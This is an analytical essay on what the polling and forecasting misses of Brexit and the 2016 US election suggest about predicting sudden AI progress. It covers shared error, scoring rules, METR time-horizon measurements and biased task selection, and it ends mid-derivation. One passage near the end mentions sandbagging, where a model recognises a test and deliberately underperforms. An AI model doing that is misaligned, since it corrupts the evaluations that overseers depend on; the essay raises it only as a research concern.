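# What the Forecasting Failures of Brexit and the 2016 US Election Imply for Predicting Abrupt AI Progress

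## The two votes, the four methods and what counts as a jump in AI

On 23 June 2016 the United Kingdom voted in a referendum to leave the European Union, the outcome known as Brexit. On 8 November the Republican Donald Trump beat the Democrat Hillary Clinton in the US presidential election. Both times, most pollsters, bettors, academics and statistical modellers had expected the other side to win.

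People who forecast artificial intelligence use methods similar to those that failed in 2016. They test current AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, much as pollsters measure current opinion. They also extrapolate past trends, trade on prediction markets and survey experts. A fault in one of these methods could therefore recur when someone uses that method to predict a sudden jump in what AI can do, whereas a fault specific to voting would not. Telling these faults apart takes care, because an election upset and a jump in AI are less alike than they look.

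### The results

Leave won by 51.9% to 48.1% on a turnout of 72.2%, according to the BBC's *EU Referendum results*. Its lead was about 1.27 million votes out of 33.6 million. England voted 53.4% for Leave, while Northern Ireland and every council area in Scotland voted Remain.

In US presidential elections, each state has a number of electors, and nearly every state awards all of them to the candidate who gets the most votes there. A candidate needs 270 of the 538 electors to become president. The Federal Election Commission's *Official 2016 Presidential General Election Results* (2017) records 304 electors for Trump and 227 for Clinton, with seven voting for other people. Clinton won the national vote by 48.18% to 46.09%, a lead of nearly 2.9 million. Trump won the presidency because he carried Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, by 10,704, 22,748 and 44,292 votes. Those margins total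 77,744 of the 136.7 million votes cast nationally. Without the three states' 46 electors, he would have fallen short of 270.

### How the forecasters worked

A poll asks a sample of people how they would vote today. It measures present opinion, but journalists routinely treat it as a prediction, as Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues (2017) point out in *Assessing the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election Popular Vote Forecasts*. Results vary from poll to poll, so aggregators average many of them. Modellers then estimate how far the average might be from the result, usually based on its errors in earlier elections, and use that estimate to convert a lead into a probability of winning.

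On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. When a contract that pays £1 if Remain wins sells for 73p, the price implies a chance of about 73%. Bookmakers' odds also imply a probability once the bookmaker's built-in margin is removed.

Expert judgment means asking people who study the subject. The Political Studies Association (2016), a British academic body, surveyed journalists, academics and pollsters about the referendum. For the American election, Graefe and colleagues questioned a panel of 15 political scientists 13 times between December 2015 and election day.

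A fundamentals model is a regression equation, fitted to past elections, that predicts the vote from conditions such as economic growth and the governing party's time in office, with little or no use of polls. Most assume that voters reward a government for good times and eventually want a change. These models can produce forecasts well before an election. Tien and Lewis-Beck (2016), in *In forecasting the 2016 election result, modelers had a good year*, list eleven academic forecasts, some of which also use polls, and the median one came out 78 days before the vote.

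### What they predicted

On the evening before the referendum, Fisher and Shorrocks (2016) gathered every usable forecast they knew of for *Final combined EU Referendum forecast*. Besides the four methods above, they included surveys that asked ordinary citizens who would win, and predictions from volunteers, some of them from the Good Judgment project, which trains amateurs to forecast.

FiveThirtyEight, the statistician Nate Silver's site, put Clinton's chance of winning the American election at 71.4% in its final forecast, The Independent reported. The Upshot, the data section of The New York Times (2016), finished at 85%. Natalie Jackson, who ran HuffPost's forecast, later recalled in the election newsletter Sabato's Crystal Ball that it had reached 98%.

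The Princeton Election Consortium, a poll-averaging site, had for some time put Clinton's chance of winning at 98–99%. Two days before the vote, the site's author, Wang (2016), defended that figure in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability*, but conceded that a more cautious assumption about polling error would give 95%. On election morning, Wang (2016) used the cautious assumption in *Final Projections 2016* and arrived at 93%.

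The market prices below come from Fisher (2017), in *Election Forecasting*. *How Accurate Were the Political Science Forecasts of the 2016 Presidential Election?* (Sabato's Crystal Ball, 2016) gives the final poll average and the final PollyVote figure. PollyVote is Graefe and colleagues' average of six methods.

| Method | Brexit: chance of Remain | Brexit: Remain's share | 2016: chance of Clinton | 2016: Clinton's share of the two-party vote |
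|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polls, averaged | 55.6% | 50.6% | – | 51.8% |
| Models built on polls | 68.5% | 52.5% | FiveThirtyEight 71.4%; Upshot 85%; Princeton 93% (headline 98–99%); HuffPost 98% | FiveThirtyEight 51.9% |
| Prediction markets | 73.4% | – | PredictIt 81%; PredictWise 89% | – |
| Bookmakers | 76.7% | 53.5% | – | – |
| Experts | 62.0% | 55.1% | – | 52.0% or more |
| Fundamentals models | – | 55.6% | – | 49.2% |
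| Citizens' expectations | 55.2% | 52.0% | – | – |
| Volunteer forecasters | 74.0% | 54.0% | – | – |
| Methods combined | 66.5% | 53.3% | – | 52.5% |
| *Result* | *Leave won* | *48.1%* | *Trump won* | *51.1%* |

A dash means there is no comparable figure. Some entries date from before the eve of the vote. The British experts answered between 24 May and 2 June, three weeks before the referendum. The American experts' entry is the lowest value their average reached in the last hundred days. The American fundamentals entry is the mean of nine models that used no voting-intention polls, most of them published in the summer. The British fundamentals entry covers several models that did not use referendum polls, but only Matt Qvortrup's predicted the vote from growth, inflation and time in office.

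No method made Leave the likelier outcome of the referendum. *Here's why pollsters and pundits got Brexit wrong* (2016), which the political scientist Chris Hanretty wrote for Good Authority the morning after, can give the opposite impression. It gives the probability of Brexit as 55.2% according to citizens and 55.6% according to polls. In the original table, both numbers are in a column headed "Probability Remain wins", so the chances of Leave were 44.8% and 44.4%. Hanretty's text supports this reading. He writes that no method had Leave ahead, and he ranks citizens as closer to the truth than polls, which makes sense only if the percentages are for Remain.

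These percentages are also rougher than they appear. Fisher and Shorrocks took the 55.6% for polls from the share of recent polls with Remain ahead, and called it a "pseudo probability". Their 55.2% for citizens is the share of respondents who expected Remain to win, with the don't-knows split evenly. Neither figure is anyone's estimate of the probability that Remain would win. Polls and citizens look accurate in hindsight partly because these crude conversions happened to give numbers near 50%.

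The fundamentals models are the exception in the American column. On average, the nine models had Trump narrowly ahead in the popular vote, which he lost, so they leaned towards the eventual president only because their popular-vote forecast was wrong. Nearly everyone else overestimated Clinton, as did 75 of the 77 individual forecasts that Graefe and colleagues' experts made in the last hundred days before the election.

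### Three meanings of "discontinuity"

Arguments about sudden AI progress often run together three different events under the word "discontinuity".

In the strict sense, a discontinuity is a jump in a measured quantity well beyond what its earlier trend implied. A natural way to measure its size is in years of progress at the old rate. If the best score on a benchmark has risen five points a year for a long time and a new model then adds thirty points at once, the jump equals six years of progress. Anyone can see it on a chart of the scores, whatever they had predicted.

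An AI model can cross a threshold without any jump in the underlying trend. Suppose a task has 100 steps, any single mistake ruins the result, and mistakes occur independently. A model that errs on 5% of steps finishes the task 0.6% of the time (0.95^100 ≈ 0.006). If the error rate halves with each new generation, the success rate rises to 28% after two halvings and 73% after four. The error rate follows a regular curve throughout, but a customer who tries the product only at the start and the end sees a useless tool become a useful one.

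A surprise is an outcome to which forecasters had given a low probability, so it depends on their expectations as much as on what happens. If everyone expected a trend to break on the date it did, the break is not a surprise. People can also be surprised by a trend that continues exactly, if they had not extrapolated it.

Small errors near a threshold produced the upsets of 2016. By Fisher's calculation, the final Brexit polls averaged 48.4% for Leave, 3.5 points below the result. Fisher's own model forecast 52% for Remain, with a 95% interval of 42% to 62%, and the actual 48.1% was well within that range. The national error in the US was smaller. The final poll average implied 51.8% of the two-party vote for Clinton, and she got 51.1%. If the national popular vote decided the presidency, the same polls would count as a success.

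A historical pattern also failed in the Brexit campaign. Fisher notes that support for change usually falls during a referendum campaign, but in 2016 it rose. In mid-March, polls averaged 55% for Remain, and Fisher's model put Remain's chance of winning at 87%. By the eve of the vote, the average had fallen to 51% and the chance to 64%. This shift of about four points took three months and was visible in the polls, so it was far from a jump of six years' progress in a day.

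This limits what the two votes can teach about AI. They are good evidence of how forecasters behave when the result is close to a threshold and a modest error puts the forecast on the wrong side, but poor evidence of whether any method can foresee a real break in a trend, because there was hardly a break to foresee. The votes were also easier to forecast in one respect, because everyone knew beforehand that the threshold was 50% of the vote or 270 electors, and on which day the votes would be counted. With AI, forecasters may not know what error rate makes a system useful until a system has passed it.

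### How to mark a probability

FiveThirtyEight's final forecast gave Trump a 29% chance of winning, while Princeton's headline forecast gave him 1%. Both could fairly be called wrong because they favoured Clinton, but their errors were very different.

The usual standard for a forecaster is calibration, which means that events happen as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. Of the events a well-calibrated forecaster calls 29% likely, about 29% happen. Measuring calibration takes a long series of forecasts, so a single election is not enough. Statisticians use scoring rules to grade one forecast against one outcome.

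The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. If the event happens, a forecast of *p* scores (1 − *p*)². The log score for the same event is the negative natural logarithm of *p*, and lower is also better. Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

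| Probability given to an event that then happened | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 29% | 0.50 | 1.24 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |

The 1% forecast scores about twice as badly as the 29% forecast on the Brier rule and nearly four times as badly on the log rule. The rules differ more sharply in the bottom two rows, where going from 1% to 0.1% barely raises the Brier score because that score cannot exceed 1. The log score has no ceiling, and a forecaster who assigns 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty. The choice between the rules matters a good deal for rare events with large consequences, which is how many people think of abrupt AI progress.

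In Good Authority's *Which election forecast was the most accurate?* (2016), Pavel Atanasov and Regina Joseph graded five final forecasts of the electoral college with the Brier rule, where lower scores are better. All five did worse than a coin flip, which would have scored 0.25. The best, from the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, scored 0.56, equivalent to giving Trump a chance of about 25%. FiveThirtyEight was not in their comparison, but its 28.6% would have scored 0.51.

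Still, a bad score on one event does not show that the forecast was unreasonable. If a model gave Trump a 29% chance, no ordinary statistical test would reject it on the evidence of his victory alone. If it gave him a 1% chance, his victory would be a one-in-a-hundred event under that model, and it would be natural to suspect the model was wrong.

Bayes' rule can quantify how much suspicion a miss justifies. If a reader initially trusts two models equally, and one gave Trump a 29% chance while the other gave him 1%, his victory shifts the odds to 29 to 1 in favour of the first. Even a reader who began by trusting the 1% model ten times as much would now favour its rival by almost three to one. A Clinton victory would have moved opinion far less, by 99 to 71 in favour of the 1% model, or about 1.4 to 1. That model would need roughly ten correct calls of that kind to make up for one miss.

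Someone who searches after the fact through several hundred forecasts made with 99% confidence will find a few failures, even if every forecaster was perfectly calibrated. The odds of 29 to 1 therefore hold only if the forecast was chosen before the result was known. The 2016 election easily meets this condition because it was widely followed before the vote.

Ranking forecasters who are closer in skill is much harder. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated that a forecaster who calls three elections in four correctly would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone tossing a coin. They calculated that separating a perfectly calibrated 89% forecaster from an 85% one would take 2,588 years. Berry (2024), in *It Is Possible to Evaluate Presidential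 Forecasts in Less than Millennia*, disputes this and argues that other statistical methods can evaluate forecasts on a practical timescale, at least those that have survived many elections.

Counting each state as a separate test of a forecaster adds less information than the number of states suggests, because polling errors within an election tend to point the same way. A forecaster who is wrong in Wisconsin is probably wrong in Michigan too. Grimmer and colleagues give the variance of a forecaster's measured accuracy over *N* states and *T* elections as σ²(1 − ρ)/(*NT*) + σ²ρ/*T*, where σ² is the variance of a single result and ρ is the correlation between any two results in the same election. Adding states shrinks only the first term. With a correlation of one half, the 50 states and the District of Columbia together carry about as much information as two independent contests. There are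 far more questions about AI than presidential elections, but the same limit applies to a hundred questions that all depend on the same burst of progress.

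## Polls and AI evaluations: errors in measuring the present

Most forecasts of the two votes relied directly or indirectly on polls, so they shared the polls' errors. Forecasts of AI progress rely in the same way on evaluations of AI models. Pollsters and evaluators both measure a small sample and infer the rest from it.

### From a sample to a published figure

A pollster starts with a list of people to contact, drawn from random telephone numbers, a voter register, or an online panel of people who signed up to take surveys. People missing from the list cannot affect the result. In the United States, automated-call polls may dial only landlines, and about half of adults had no landline in 2016, according to *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States*. Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues wrote it for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters'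 professional body.

Most people on the list then don't answer. The British online pollster YouGov estimated that as few as 5% of people respond to a telephone poll. A low response rate biases the poll if one side's supporters are more likely to answer, but not if the people who answer vote like those who don't.

Pollsters correct for part of this by weighting, which means counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less. Suppose graduates make up 35% of a state's voters and favour Clinton by 55 to 45, while everyone else favours Trump by the same margin. Clinton's true share is 48.5%, which puts her three points behind. If half of the respondents are graduates, the unweighted poll shows a tie. Counting each graduate as 0.7 of a person and each non-graduate as 1.3 brings her share back to 48.5%. But the pollster has to ask about education first, and has to think it matters.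 When graduates and non-graduates vote alike, the same unrepresentative sample gives an accurate result, so a pollster can omit this correction for years without noticing the problem.

Pollsters must then guess which respondents will vote, based on what people say about their plans or on who voted last time. They also have to decide how to treat those who answer "don't know".

Published polls usually include a margin of error. For a random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin on a candidate's share is at most 1/√*n*, or about three points for a sample of 1,000. The margin on the lead between two candidates is about twice that. These margins cover only random sampling error, not errors from nonresponse, weighting or turnout estimates.

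### What went wrong in the American polls

AAPOR set up its committee in the spring of 2016, months before the polling failure. The committee measured the difference between a candidate's lead in the polls and the lead in the actual vote. It reported both the average size of these errors and the average when errors in opposite directions cancel. The second average shows how far the polls leaned to one side.

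| Polls in roughly the last two weeks | Average error in the lead (points) | Average lean towards Clinton (points) |
|---|---|---|
| National | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| All states | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| 13 battleground states | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Other states | 6.4 | 3.3 |

The 2016 national polls were good, with an average error half the 4.4 points typical since 1936. The error was also smaller than in 2012, when the polls drew little criticism. The state polls were worse than in any of the four previous presidential elections. On average, they erred in Clinton's favor by 6.5 points in Wisconsin, between four and five in Pennsylvania, and 3.5 in Michigan. Trump won each of those states by less than one point.

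Kennedy and colleagues found the best evidence for two causes of the 2016 polling errors, one of which was that many pollsters, especially those polling individual states, did not adjust for education. People with more schooling are more likely to take part in surveys, and in 2016 they were also more likely to vote for Clinton.

The other cause was that people decided late. About 13% of voters in Wisconsin, Florida and Pennsylvania chose a candidate in the final week. They preferred Trump by nearly 30 points in Wisconsin and by 17 in the other two states. If earlier polls had counted them as evenly split, their late choices would have moved the lead by almost four points in Wisconsin (0.13 × 30) and about two in Florida and Pennsylvania. A large part of the Wisconsin miss may therefore have come from voters deciding after the polls were taken, rather than from measurement error.

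A third finding has two possible explanations. Some respondents revealed only after the election that they had voted for Trump, and they outnumbered those who did the same for Clinton. They may have hidden their support from the interviewer, as the "shy Trump" theory holds, or they may have decided late. The committee ran several other tests of the theory and found no evidence for it.

Misjudged turnout is a less likely cause of the polling errors. Turnout rose more in heavily Republican counties than in heavily Democratic ones, so pollsters who expected a repeat of 2012 may have counted too few rural white voters. But when the committee examined the pollsters' turnout models, it found small and inconsistent effects.

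A single success is a poor basis for judging a method. In the battleground states in 2016, polls that used only automated calls had the smallest average error, at 2.7 points, compared with 3.8 for live interviewers dialling random numbers and 3.9 for online panels. Most of these automated polls could not reach people without a landline, who tend to be younger and more often Democratic. Leaving them out happened to do little harm because turnout among the young and among African Americans was not especially high that year. Automated polls had no particular advantage in 2008 or 2012.

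The direction of polling error is also hard to predict. Polls underestimated the Democrats in 2000 and 2012 and the Republicans in 2016, and the committee compared the direction in any given year to a coin flip. Pollsters therefore could not have removed the 2016 error by subtracting the 2012 error.

### Two kinds of British poll

Eight companies published final estimates for the EU referendum. Five had Remain ahead, two had Leave ahead and one had a tie, according to an analysis in The Conversation. None of them overestimated Leave.

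Telephone and online polls had disagreed for months, which was a warning. For much of the campaign, telephone polls had Remain at about 55%, while online polls had the sides level. Two random samples of 1,000 people will often differ by a point or two, but a lasting five-point gap between dozens of polls means at least one method is biased. In the final four weeks, by YouGov's count, telephone polls gave Remain an average lead of 2.7 points, while online polls gave Leave an average lead of 1.8. YouGov blamed the telephone samples for containing too many graduates. As an online pollster, it had an interest in saying so, but the explanation fits what AAPOR found in America, and the two final polls that had Leave ahead were both online. But YouGov's own last poll had Remain winning by 52 to 48.

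British pollsters had less reason than the Americans to anticipate the education problem. Voters in British general elections had mostly split by class, and polling companies did not routinely ask about education. The referendum split graduates from non-graduates, and because it was a one-off, pollsters had no earlier result to test their methods against.

Before the Brexit vote, many polling companies changed how they handled turnout and undecided voters for their final figures, which added to the polls' error. The eight final polls averaged 52% for Remain. According to a calculation in The Conversation, the average would have been 50% if the companies had kept their earlier methods. Remain lost with 48.1%, so the late adjustments produced about half of the four-point error.

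### Why a larger sample does not help

In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (2018), Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild, Goel and Gelman compared 4,221 late polls with the results of 608 American state-level elections held between 1998 and 2014. The typical error in a candidate's share was about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what the stated margins of error implied. Polls of the same election also tended to err in the same direction, by about two points on average.

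That common part is a shared error, which pushes many people's estimates in the same direction. Averaging doesn't reduce it. If each of 100 polls has an independent error of three points and a shared error of two, averaging them reduces the independent error to 0.3 points but leaves the shared error at two.

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng derived an exact expression for the error of an unrepresentative sample. As Meng (2018) shows in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, the gap between the average in a sample and the average in the whole population is always

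error = ρ × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × σ

The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of answers across the population. It is larger when people's answers differ more, and equals 0.5 for a yes-or-no question that splits the public evenly. In the middle term, *f* is the fraction of the population in the sample, so the term is zero if everyone responds. The first term, ρ, is the correlation between what a person would answer and whether that person is in the sample. Random sampling keeps ρ extremely close to zero. When one side's supporters are more reluctant to respond, ρ moves away from zero, and pollsters cannot calculate it from their own data, which contain nothing about the people who didn't respond.

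Meng applied this to 2016. He guessed that the campaign's polls together reached about 1% of eligible voters, or 2,315,570 people, and supposed that Trump's supporters were 0.1 percentage points less likely than other people to respond. If the public is evenly split, the response rates are 0.95% for Trump's supporters and 1.05% for everyone else. Multiplying ρ (about −0.005) by the middle term (√99, or 9.95) and σ (0.5) gives about −0.025, so the combined polls would put Trump at 47.5% when his true support was 50%.

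A random sample of only 400 people has a typical error of the same size, since 0.5/√400 is also 0.025, so the 2.3 million responses are about as accurate as 400 random ones. Treating them as a random sample would give a margin of error of less than a tenth of a point, when a realistic margin would be about five points. More polling with the same imbalance would not have helped. If the polls had reached twice as many people, at response rates of 1.9% and 2.1%, they would still have put Trump at 47.5%.

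Some evidence supports the figure of −0.005. Meng took a large academic survey, kept the 35,829 respondents whose votes researchers had confirmed in official records, and compared their answers with the result in each state. The correlation centred on about −0.005 for Trump's supporters and was near zero for Clinton's. Meng deliberately left out the usual demographic weights to isolate the effect of who responds, so the example exaggerates the error in published polls. A correlation of −0.005 would distort the lead by five points, while the final national polls overstated Clinton's lead by just over one. Weighting evidently reduces the error when pollsters use the right variables.

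### Tasks in place of voters

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes a widely shared chart of their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR collects tasks, times skilled people on them, and has the model attempt them too. It then fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. A 50% time horizon of four hours means that the model succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person four hours, though the model may finish them in minutes.

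In an AI evaluation, the tasks correspond to the voters in a poll. A tester wants to know how well a model would do on all work of some kind, and observes it on a couple of hundred examples. The choice of tasks can bias the result, but non-response in the ordinary sense cannot, because the model attempts every task it receives.

Meng's reasoning applies directly to AI evaluations. Suppose a model can do half the tasks in some occupation, and the tasks it can do are three times as likely to be included in the test as the ones it can't. Its score will be about 75%. Choosing 50,000 tasks this way instead of 500 would narrow the margin of error but leave the score at about 75%.

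There is good reason to expect an imbalance of this kind, because tasks that are easy to check are more likely to be included in a test, and models tend to be better at them. METR's original tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with clear criteria for success. A computer can often check the answers, which makes such tasks easy to use both in tests and in reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding successful attempts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, reports that this kind of training has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

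METR's own November 2026 update supports this. It added longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, though coding results continued to improve exponentially.

Trials on ordinary office work support the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale.

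In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap by converting models' ECI scores into the time horizons they would imply on METR's tasks, then comparing these with figures from OpenAI and Google about work inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are shaky because the longer estimates come from a conversion, and critics have objected that the ECI may be the wrong scale for it. An 80% standard is also severe for real work, because no model can meet it at any task length if more than a fifth of requests are impossible or hopelessly vague. Even so, it would take a lot of vagueness to explain all of a 33-fold gap, which is about five doublings.

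A pollster who finds too many graduates in a sample can look up the right number in a census, but nobody has a list of all the work in software engineering, let alone in research, that shows how much of it is tidy and how much is messy. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, it acknowledged having no rigid criteria for selecting tasks and thought the new ones probably differed slightly in difficulty from the old. The change shortened the measured doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied growth over a year from tenfold to seventeenfold.

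### Tests that models outgrow

AI models regularly become too capable for the tests used to measure them, a problem that polls of voters don't have. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, testers need plenty of tasks that the model fails, and these run out as models improve. The fitted curve of success rate against task length still crosses 50%, but it does so at lengths where there are few or no tasks, so small chance differences determine the estimate.

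Early in 2026, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference of about two years of progress at the rate time horizons grew from 2019 to 2025. Measurements this imprecise could fail to show that a new model was a full year ahead of the trend, or could make an ordinary model look like a leap. METR later added a warning to its time-horizon chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

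The choice of curve also affects time-horizon estimates. METR (2026) found in March that reasonable alternatives would lower recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% time horizons by up to 100%. Individual groups of tasks can also have a large effect. About 15% of the tasks were public, and leaving them out cut the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, mainly because the model had done so well on one public set.

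Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. Testers therefore often estimate how long a person would need, and an error in the estimate becomes an error in the time horizon. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), says in its full title that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

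Some of these errors matter less for spotting a jump than for knowing where models stand. If every time horizon on the chart is twice as long as it should be, the growth rate is still correct. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. Individual time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The reanalysis did not test whether METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could distort the trend itself. It also kept the same tasks, and METR's revision in January shows that replacing tasks can shift the trend by more than 10%.

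The scale can also produce an apparent jump. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take people rises from about two minutes to 30. If a model improves steadily, its time horizon will therefore rise from three minutes to 30 much faster than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Someone who saw only the chart could mistake this feature of the tasks for a break in the trend.

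### Models with better tools, and models nobody can test

Pollsters try to record what voters already intend. An AI model's score, by contrast, depends partly on the prompt, the working time and the harness that the tester gives it. The harness is the software that lets a model run commands, read files and correct its mistakes. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the improvement software engineers noticed in 2025 came from two commercial harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and that METR tested neither. If that is right, METR's results for the period were too low as a guide to what engineers could do with AI, even though the selection of tidy tasks made them too high as a guide to ordinary work. Testers, like pollsters, can't assume that their errors are always in the same direction.

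A better harness can also arrive suddenly. Customers then find that the same model can do jobs it could not do the month before, although its benchmark score has not changed.

AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, and outsiders cannot test those models. Kinniment and colleagues evaluated public models. As with the late deciders in Wisconsin, an accurate measurement is out of date by the time it matters. An unreleased model produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, so no test of public models could have measured the system responsible.

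An evaluator's access to a company does not fully solve this problem for the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Pollsters can publish their tables, but outside forecasters have to take METR's judgment on trust. METR itself thought much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations.

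### Which polling faults carry over

The theory that voters hid their intentions from pollsters does not carry over to AI. The evidence for it was poor even in 2016, and it depends on people feeling embarrassed in front of an interviewer. Researchers worry that a model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which they call sandbagging. This would be a real source of error, but it would come from the model's training, and studying American or British voters does not help estimate how common it is.

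Unrepresentative samples are a worse problem for AI evaluations than for polls, because AI testers have no census with which to correct them. Shared methods are a problem for both. If a computer marks the answers in ten different benchmarks, all ten probably favour the same kind of task, and an index that averages them keeps the bias. In the British polls, averaging the telephone figure of 55% with the online figure of 50% would have put Remain at 52.5%, which was wrong. The gap between the two figures was more useful than their average, and it was visible months before the vote. The gap between benchmark scores and trials on real work deserves the same attention.

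AI testers also have no official results to check their estimates against. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues could measure how wrong polls usually are because they could compare them with 608 election results. Without an equivalent for AI models, nobody can calculate how far the true error of a time horizon exceeds its published interval. The polling record suggests that the error does exceed the interval, though not necessarily by the factor of two found for polls.

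How much a measurement error matters depends on the question. A time horizon that is wrong by a factor of two is off by one doubling, or roughly three to seven months of progress at the rates METR has measured. That matters little for a forecast of the 2030s, but it can change the answer to whether a model has already passed a dangerous threshold, just as a few points decided the answer for pollsters in Wisconsin.

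## How small polling errors became near-certain forecasts

The state polls of 2016 overstated Clinton's lead by three points on average, which is an ordinary error. Modellers who allowed for an error of that size considered her only a moderate favourite, while others using almost the same polls said she was nearly certain to win. The modellers differed over how to turn a lead into a probability, and people who model AI progress face the same problem.

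### From state polls to a probability

A poll-based model starts from the average of recent polls in each state. The statistician Drew Linzer used nearly 1,400 state polls plus some economic and political background, according to Votamatic's *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?*. Since any average may be wrong, the modeller assumes a distribution of errors, usually a bell curve centred on zero. A computer draws a random error for each state, adds it to the polled lead, and awards the state's electors to whoever is ahead. After thousands of simulated elections, Clinton's probability of winning is the share in which she reaches 270 electors.

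The modeller has to decide how large the polling errors are and how far the states share them. Suppose a candidate leads by 2 points in each of three states and needs to win only one. The error in each lead has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so about two-thirds of errors are smaller than that. The candidate has a 28% chance of losing any given state, because that happens only if the polls overstated the lead by more than 2 points, or 0.57 standard deviations.

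If a candidate has a 28% chance of losing each of three states and the polling errors are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.28 × 0.28 × 0.28, or about 2%. But if the states share a single error, the candidate loses either all three or none, so the chance of losing all three is 28%.

| Polling errors in the three states | Chance of losing all three | Chance of winning the election |
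|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2% | 98% |
| Correlation of one half | 9% | 91% |
| Fully shared | 28% | 72% |

The polls are identical in every row, and so is the chance of losing any one state.

Treating state results as independent can make an upset look much less likely than it is. FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 23.0% chance in Pennsylvania and 16.5% in Wisconsin, according to Chance's *Epic Fail?*. If the two results were independent, his chance of winning both would be 3.8%. If he won Pennsylvania whenever he won Wisconsin, it would be 16.5%, more than four times as high. FiveThirtyEight assumed that similar states tend to move together. Reuters, which put Clinton's chance at 90%, did not allow for this, according to Quartz.

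### Why Wang and Silver disagreed

On the day of the vote, Quanta Magazine's *Why Nate Silver and Sam Wang Are Wrong* (2016) contrasted Wang's near-certainty of a Clinton victory with the much lower probability Silver gave her. The two hardly disagreed about what the polls showed. Linzer, whose model gave Trump a 12% chance, wrote on Votamatic that every poll-based model had the same best guess, in which Clinton won the same states and 323 electors. Silver's FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a better chance because it allowed for more error in the polls.

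Wang explained the gap in a December 2016 post on the Princeton Election Consortium. On the eve of the election, he had set the error shared by all states at less than one percentage point, while FiveThirtyEight's uncertainty corresponded to about four points.

A simple calculation nearly reproduces the whole range of forecasts. It models the election as a single contest in which the leader is 2 points ahead, and varies only the standard deviation of the shared error.

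| Standard deviation of the shared error in the lead | Chance that a 2-point lead holds |
|---|---|
| 0.8 points | 99% |
| 1 point | 98% |
| 2 points | 84% |
| 3 points | 75% |
| 4 points | 69% |

The real models had many more parts, but most of those parts made little difference to the headline.

Past polling errors supported the larger number. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found a shared error of about two points on a candidate's share, which amounts to four points on the lead. Their data ended in 2014, so a modeller could have made a similar estimate before the 2016 vote.

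Wang had started with something close to it. In the comments below the December post, he said that his shared error was 3 points earlier in the campaign and that he had set it to shrink over time, which is why Clinton's probability rose. Some uncertainty does fall as a vote approaches, because people have less time to change their minds. But if polls include too many graduates in July, they probably still will in November, so that error does not shrink as the vote approaches.

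Some critics thought that even Silver's number was too exact. An article in Nautilus argued that publishing a figure like 71.4% was misleading because small changes in the shared error cause large swings in the probability. The table supports the objection to reporting a decimal place, but it also shows that the highest probabilities are the most sensitive to the shared error. Raising that error from 3 points to 4 lowers the leader's chance by about 6 percentage points, while raising it from 1 to 2 lowers the leader's chance by about 14 and multiplies the underdog's by seven.

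### The error that averaging leaves

Aggregators had good reason to trust averages, which had worked well in 2012, as Quanta Magazine (2016) noted. But averaging leaves shared errors in place, and this limit has an exact form. Suppose *n* forecasts each have an error variance of *s*², and any two of the errors have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the average is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, divided by *n*²:

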